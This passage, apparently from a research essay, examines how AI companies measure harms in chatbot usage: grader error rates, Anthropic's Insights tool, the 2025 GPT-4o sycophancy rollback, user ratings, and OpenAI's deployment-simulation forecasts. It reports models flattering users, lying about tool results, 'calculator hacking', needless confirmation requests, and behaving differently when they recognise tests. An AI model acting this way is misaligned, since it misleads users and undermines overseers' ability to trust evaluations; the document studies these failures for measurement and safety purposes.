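| Harm doubles | 200 | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 15% |
| False-alarm rate doubles | 100 | 90 | 2,000 | 2,090 | 4% |
| Detection falls to 60% | 100 | 60 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 6% |

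If harm doubles, the number of flags rises by only 8%, which a company could easily dismiss as ordinary variation. Doubling the false-alarm rate raises flags by 92%, even though the amount of harm hasn't changed. If the grader misses 40 of the 100 harmful cases instead of 10, flags fall by less than 3%.

OpenAI's grader may be much more accurate than the one in this example. The company reported signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, which is also one in 10,000. If that figure counts every flagged message, false alarms make up at most 0.01% of messages, a tenth of the rate in the example. But if they made up 0.005%, half of the flags would still be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases, but it didn't publish its rates of false alarms and missed cases or explain whether it had corrected for them.

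The rates for weekly users have a further problem, because each conversation is another chance for a false alarm. If one flagged conversation is enough to count a user, and people have ten conversations a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.007% per conversation would flag about 0.07% of users. That equals OpenAI's entire figure for psychosis and mania, even if none of those users had symptoms. If people began to use ChatGPT twice as often, the share of falsely flagged users would roughly double. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence than a single conversation, but it doesn't specify this in its published description.

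### Correcting for known errors

If a company knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the count with the formula from the previous section, (Q − b) / (a − b). Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here a is 0.9, b is 0.001, and Q, the share of conversations flagged, is 0.00109. The correction gives 0.00009 / 0.899, or about one in 10,000, which is the true rate even though 92% of the flags are wrong.

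When harm is this rare, even a slight drift in the error rates makes the corrected estimate badly wrong. Suppose harm stays at 100 cases in a million but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. A company that still uses the old rate will estimate 211 cases. If the rate instead falls to 0.09%, the estimate will be minus 11. The company would recognize a negative count as an error, but it could easily accept 211 as correct.

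The correction is much more robust for common behaviours. If the true rate were 20%, doubling the false-alarm rate would raise the corrected estimate only to 20.1%. An AI company can therefore trust a corrected rate for requests for coding help, for example, far more than one for psychosis, even with the same grader.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure accurately enough even when it doesn't change over time. If experts check 10,000 harmless conversations, they should find about ten false alarms, but they could easily find five or fifteen by chance. Finding five would make the corrected estimate 656 cases in a million instead of 100, and finding fifteen would make it negative.

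Missed cases are harder to study because nobody knows which unflagged conversations to read. Researchers can instead create test cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes a test of the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were on. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts.

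The test concerned parental alerts, which may use a stricter threshold than OpenAI's prevalence estimates, so its results can't be used as the detection rate for those estimates. But it raises the possibility that detection depends on how long someone has used the service. If the same were true of the prevalence grader, an influx of new users would lower its detection rate, and correcting with the old rate would give an estimate that was too low.

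### How Anthropic summarises conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic's main tool for studying usage is Anthropic Insights, called Clio until 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe the original design in *Clio* (2024). Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It leaves out names and other identifying details. The program tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions.

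For open-ended questions, the program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. A standard method called k-means then groups the embeddings into clusters. Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, and the program arranges the clusters into broader categories. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

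Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. The program drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, reports that this model grades each description from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. Anthropic hired outside testers at Imperial College London to attack a set of results in 2026. In two weeks they identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

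To validate the tool, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and checked whether it could recover how common each topic was. The tool put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can identify what people talk about. But answering a question such as "did the assistant flatter the user?" requires more judgment than identifying a topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that the 2024 paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions.

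Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) compares Claude's labels with those of three people on 100 emotional conversations. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation and 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user. That is accurate enough to compare common categories, but the check can't show how well Claude detects rare harms, because 100 conversations will almost certainly contain no example of something that occurs once in 10,000. A grader that always answered "no" would miss every case of such a harm and still agree with people 99.99% of the time. The conversations also came from users who had chosen to share them, for example by reporting a bug, and they may differ from other users' conversations.

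The closest thing to a safety validation was a comparison with the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect misuse. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had mistakenly flagged requests for help with résumés and descriptions of monsters' fighting abilities in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

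Tamkin's team treated Claude's ratings as the truth in this comparison, much as Google treated doctors' reports of flu-like illness. A correlation of 0.71 between two automatic measures can't show which is right when they disagree, and both might miss the same cases.

Insights is probably more useful for discovering kinds of misuse than for counting them. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but Anthropic's staff found a network of automated spam accounts by following up on the cluster. For safety investigations like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and lets a small number of staff trace results to accounts. In ordinary research runs, the minimum size removes rare cases by design. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that even without it, the tool is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme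 misuse.

Anthropic's 2026 guidance for researchers describes how the tool can exaggerate harm. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. The instructions for writing cluster descriptions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, so that real harms don't go unnoticed. Claude also tends to use strong language, and can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, so a change in a cluster's size may not reflect a change in usage. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories for counting, with an option for "nothing notable", and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

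### Rates that move while harm stays the same

Revising a taxonomy, the set of definitions that a grader applies, can change a rate even if the conversations stay the same. After trial runs for its study of emotional conversations, Anthropic merged psychotherapy and counselling into one category and excluded requests to write something, such as an advertisement for a coaching business. Both changes were sensible, but a company that made the second one between two reports would show a fall in emotional conversations caused only by the new definition. OpenAI's count of suicidal users would rise if it began to include implicit signs, as its count of messages already does.

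A new grader can have an even larger effect. Suppose a company makes the grader in the earlier example more sensitive, so that it detects 95% of cases instead of 90%, but this raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The company now finds five more real cases in every million conversations, and the number of flags rises from 1,090 to about 3,095. The change might be worthwhile if people review the flags and help the users concerned, but on a chart of flags over time, harm would appear to have nearly tripled. Companies are likely to change graders often. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, partly because newer models should protect privacy better.

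Companies can deal with both problems by running the old and new versions on the same conversations and publishing both results. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when it ran its new tests on the August model so readers could compare the two models on the same questions. This approach would be equally useful for measuring prevalence, if the company has kept suitable conversations from the earlier period and is allowed to analyse them again.

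Changes in who uses the system are harder to deal with, because the new conversations come from different people. Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot and 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, show signs of suicidal intent. Another 200 million people then join, mostly to use it at work, and only 0.05% of them show such signs. The overall rate falls from 0.15% to 0.13%, even though nobody's condition has changed and the number of users showing signs has risen by 100,000. The fall might look like a success for the company's safety work. Separate rates for old and new users would show that it came from the new users.

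Separate rates don't help if the grader is less accurate for the new users. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people can read and check. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's traffic. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations, a restriction that protects users' privacy.

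## Can users' approval stand in for safety?

Chatbot companies let users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings could serve as a proxy for safety if people rate a chatbot badly when it misleads or upsets them. OpenAI relied on them in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and had to withdraw the update within days.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

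### Ratings as a training target

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

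A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest response wins by 0.69 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering response wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering response wins whenever ratings count for more than 40%, even though users still rate the honest one fairly well.

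OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test with the ratings signal removed, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

### Ratings as evidence for launch

OpenAI also used ratings when deciding whether to release the update. Its automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later described this as the wrong call.

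Four employees told The New York Times that users in the trial were also more likely to come back daily, in an investigation that Khaleej Times ran as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI.

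OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review.

In either case, users enjoyed the fault, so the A/B test was badly suited to finding it. Training had pushed the model towards responses that people would rate highly, and the trial then checked whether they did. This was a little like judging the heart drugs in CAST by counting premature heartbeats. The good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the model was free of such faults.

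Taking ratings out of training would not have solved the whole problem. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a forum post about the episode, argues that launch tests shape a model even if nobody trains on the results. Reinforcement learning keeps the changes that raise a score, and a company that releases only the updates that raise retention does the same on a larger scale. This pushes the model in the same direction, though probably much more weakly, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas training involves many small adjustments.

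### How users helped to expose the fault

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Google took far longer to address Flu Trends' overestimates.

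So user feedback failed before the launch and helped after it, probably partly because far more people were using the model. If one user in 1,000 complains, a trial with 10,000 people produces ten complaints, which are easy to overlook among thousands of thumbs-ups, while 500 million users produce 500,000. The change was also easy to notice. If the model had become more flattering in small steps, it might never have drawn such a reaction. OpenAI hasn't explained how much it learned from ratings and how much from written complaints or its own staff, some of whom had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

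OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, which should help more with flattery that users tire of than with flattery they continue to enjoy.

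OpenAI graded GPT-5's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the model's system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Measuring sycophancy directly is clearly better than inferring its absence from users' approval. But sycophancy scores now serve as both a training target and a test, as ratings did in April. If the same grader or a similar one was used for both, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

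### Do people approve of conversations that may harm them?

The GPT-4o episode concerned one update, while the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues allows a broader comparison between approval and risk. Its grader rated each conversation's disempowerment potential separately for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

For beliefs, Claude might leave a small factual error uncorrected in a mild case, validate a questionable belief in a moderate one, and confirm a delusion or make up information in a severe one. For value judgments and actions, the rating depends more on how much decision-making the user hands over to Claude. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while leaving many decisions in different parts of life to Claude is severe.

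The screening model passed about 7% of the conversations on for grading. The rates below combine figures from the paper and from a summary by Anthropic:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

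The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. These rates are rough, because the grader's rating exactly matched a human's in only 74% of 350 comparisons, drawn from just 50 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this. The paper charts these rates without stating the percentages, but the gap can't be larger than about 20 points.

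Part of the gap may come from timing. The monthly approval rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Flagged conversations also became more common, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when people approved of nearly everything more often. The team checked that the pattern held across topics but used one baseline for the whole period. Timing could explain at most four points of the gap, because no month's approval rate was above 83.7%. The ratings also came from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

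When there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, approval was well below the baseline for distorted value judgments and actions, but above it for distorted beliefs. People who had sent a message written by Claude sometimes complained later that "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

This reversal is less surprising than it sounds, because the grader often identified a distorted action by whether the user expressed regret. People who say in a conversation that they regret taking Claude's advice tend to give that conversation a thumbs-down. The result therefore doesn't show that most people who act on bad advice later disapprove of it. The finding on value judgments is especially weak, since the team could not find a confirmed example to check that classifier against.

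The exception for beliefs matters more for safety. People who hold a false belief don't know it is false, so there is little reason to expect them to give a bad rating to a conversation that confirms it. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic noted that users typically became more positive as they talked, and took this as a sign that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns. The later finding undermines that inference, because someone whose delusion Claude has just confirmed may also sound happier.

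Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass on users' preference for disempowering responses. They used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless responses highly, and whose scores are used in training. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgment, they generated 32 responses and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected responses were about as disempowering as the average response. So the model's scores did not strongly favour disempowering responses, as users' raw ratings suggested they might, but did not count against them either.

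The label can be debatable. In one of their examples, a tired user who had not eaten by the afternoon asked the AI to "just decide for me". The preference model favoured a response that ordered the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. The grader labelled this disempowering, though many people would consider it sensible help. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer.

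### The apparent rise during 2025

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. In its summary, Anthropic says potentially disempowering conversations are increasing, but the paper's claim is more cautious because the trend comes only from conversations that people chose to rate.

Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations for the increase. Personal topics made up a growing share of the ratings, but flagged conversations also became more common within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't explain all of it. The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, and an effect of the new models alone should have appeared at once. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people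 may have started giving feedback.

Better models could also have produced the rise without any additional risk. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation, 400 of them because Claude failed at a task, and 30 of the conversations are potentially disempowering. If a new model halves the failures and the 200 users whose tasks now succeed don't leave ratings, 800 ratings remain. The potentially disempowering share rises from 3% to 3.75%, although the number of such conversations is still 30. The approval rate would rise too, because most of the missing ratings would have been thumbs-downs. This explanation fits the data fairly well, since the share of ratings about software development fell during the year.

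The paper also reports that mental-health conversations were flagged more often in months when they were more popular, with a correlation of 0.92, while the correlation for software development was −0.92. These figures add little evidence because they come from only about 14 months of data with strong trends. Any two quantities that climb steadily for a year will be highly correlated, whether or not users prefer riskier conversations.

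### What approval measures

A rating records how someone felt about a response or conversation when they clicked the button. It is useful evidence of whether the AI was helpful or pleasant, and a sudden rise in thumbs-downs is a good reason to investigate. A rating is much weaker evidence of harm that the user hasn't noticed or that appears only later.

People may not use the thumbs buttons even for harm they notice. In the user tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant response. When the scenario involved potential harm, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A count of thumbs-downs could therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

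Retention and engagement are also flawed signs of safety because people who become dependent on a product keep returning to it, which improves its retention figures. Anthropic found signs of severe reliance or dependency in about one in 2,500 Claude conversations.

Meta raised engagement with its AI characters by aiming for it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. The team handled safety separately and did not present engagement as evidence of it. Even for training, they relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering. A week is also too short to find out whether more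 engaged users end up better off or more dependent.

When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. They valued the model, but the figure doesn't measure whether it was good for them, because a novelist who liked its style and a person whose delusions it confirmed would each count as one daily user.

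## Do misbehaviour rates in past traffic predict those of the next model?

Ratings and retention describe a model that people already use. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has usage data only for its predecessor. The simplest estimate is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. OpenAI has tried to improve on this by replaying old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

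1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list.
4. A grader labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the grader's instructions.
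5. After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Freezing the grader prevents a new definition or a more sensitive grader from changing the measured rate between forecast and outcome. But the method then tests whether a developer can predict the rate its grader will measure, which may differ from the true rate. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high.

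The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. These versions reason in writing before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

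The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are a better test. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, it made the replay more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the forecasts could not have been fitted to them.

### Successes and failures for GPT-5.4

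The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the persistence forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
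| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's most successful forecast was for lying about tools. The rate tripled, which GPT-5.2's rate alone could not have predicted, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been about three times too low.

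Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The team also tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

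These percentages come from only 13 cases across three model changes. The simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed the test, so the test predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the difficult prompts got 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the 92% in its summary without mentioning that it covers only large changes.

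### The persistence forecast is hard to beat

The study's main test was whether the simulation would beat the persistence forecast across all 20 categories. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

N is the number of replies checked, K is the number flagged, and p is the forecast share. A lower penalty is better. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test gave no evidence that simulation was better overall (p-value 0.66).

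This result depends largely on a few common behaviours, which contribute most to the score. The simulation would have had the lower average penalty if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by much more if lying about tools were excluded. The team had originally registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 because of a transcription error. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

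The simulation was closer than the persistence forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues think that their replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when the real rate hardly moves. They also argue that developers most need to predict large changes.

That is true, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change. Selecting them afterwards puts the persistence forecast at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category selected. The simulation still did worse than the persistence forecast in three of these categories, all of which matter for safety: calculator hacking, emotional reliance, and replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs. Encouragement of emotional reliance rose to two and a half times its old rate, while the simulation predicted a slight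 fall.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and category. As with Flu Trends, a high correlation doesn't show much, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the persistence forecast.

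The typical error was similar too. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 times for all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the persistence forecast also had a median error of about 1.5 times.

Making the replay more realistic did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, predicted that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The more realistic replay lowered the forecast to 36.5, which was further from the measured rate of 63.4.

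### Changed conversations or an imperfect replay

A forecast can miss because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, the team ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / measured rate = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / measured rate)

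The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations by comparing the same model in the same replay software on old and new conversations. The second compares the replay with the real service on the same kind of conversations. Suppose the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000, the replay on new conversations gives 40, and the measured rate is 50. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the imperfect replay made it too low by a further factor of 1.25. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

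The imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are also hard to replay, because a web search today may not return what it returned in January. This would fit the failure on calculator hacking, which depends on a browser tool.

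This is fairly encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the finding comes from similar models released within seven months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how well the method would work for a model that lets people do something quite new.

Conversations also change while a model is in service. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most. OpenAI updates its system prompts during a deployment, so users did not cause all of the weekly variation.

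A developer who sees a modest rise after a release therefore can't assume that the new model caused it. The variation also suggests replaying only the latest conversations, much as the better flu models excluded old search data. The team's GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before they began measuring GPT-5.4.

### What outsiders can do with old public chats

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. The team tested whether outsiders could use the method by repeating it with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

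The average combines kinds of misbehaviour that were predicted with very different accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained at most two user messages, which gave a model few opportunities to misreport a long task. The conversations still elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate.

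Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the main study, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 without the chain of thought, a difference that could be due to chance. Public chats therefore seem good enough for a rough check on ordinary conversations, but not for agents.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For 11 models, their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents situations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The correlation might mean that ordinary chats reveal serious risks, but the researchers point out that common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may drive both rankings.

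### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently during a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests, depending on the kind of standard test they came from. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

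The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The result shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it thinks about whether it is being tested while it works. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, such as scheming or cheating, the model wrote that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about graders or oversight in 62% and 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, all three of the team's measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations.

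Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks it believes are real and 0.2% of tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises 99% of standard tests, the measured cheating rate will be about 0.22%, one-ninth of the rate users will experience. If it mistakes 5% of replayed conversations for tests, the rate in replays will be about 1.9%. The study didn't measure such a gap in behaviour, but its automated monitors more often judged that the model's awareness had influenced its decisions in standard tests than in replays.

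A developer that relies only on standard tests can't know whether a good result will carry over to real use. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, because developers choose difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, describes a case where tests and live use gave different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, but live experiments found no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. The live experiments may have missed a rare problem, or the test may have exaggerated it. Standard tests are still necessary for finding failures too rare to appear in a sample of conversations.

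### Forecasts for newer models

OpenAI never properly checked its next forecasts. It made them in April 2026 by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 before releasing the new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July OpenAI had changed its replay software too much to compare the forecasts fairly with the real rates. The company promised to prioritise such checks in future. They matter because a forecast that nobody can check provides little more accountability than an ordinary test.

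For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, which should remove any bias that affects both replays. On the GPT-5.4 data, this method improves the forecast for harassment but worsens the one for help with non-violent crimes. The harassment replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives about 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's measured rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For help with non-violent crimes, the same correction changes the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the measured rate was 11.4.

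The newer replay reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI predicted that with GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and bad mental-health responses would fall by about 40%. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories, up to about two could pass by luck.

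The replay also showed no calculator hacking. The earlier replay missed most of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, so this result is reassuring only if the new software can reproduce the behaviour when it exists.

### Forecasting what coding agents will do

Agents are harder to replay because they change files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to simulate the tools. This simulator receives the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Williams and colleagues showed a judge model a real transcript and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had these aids, the judge picked the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected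 from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it did not.

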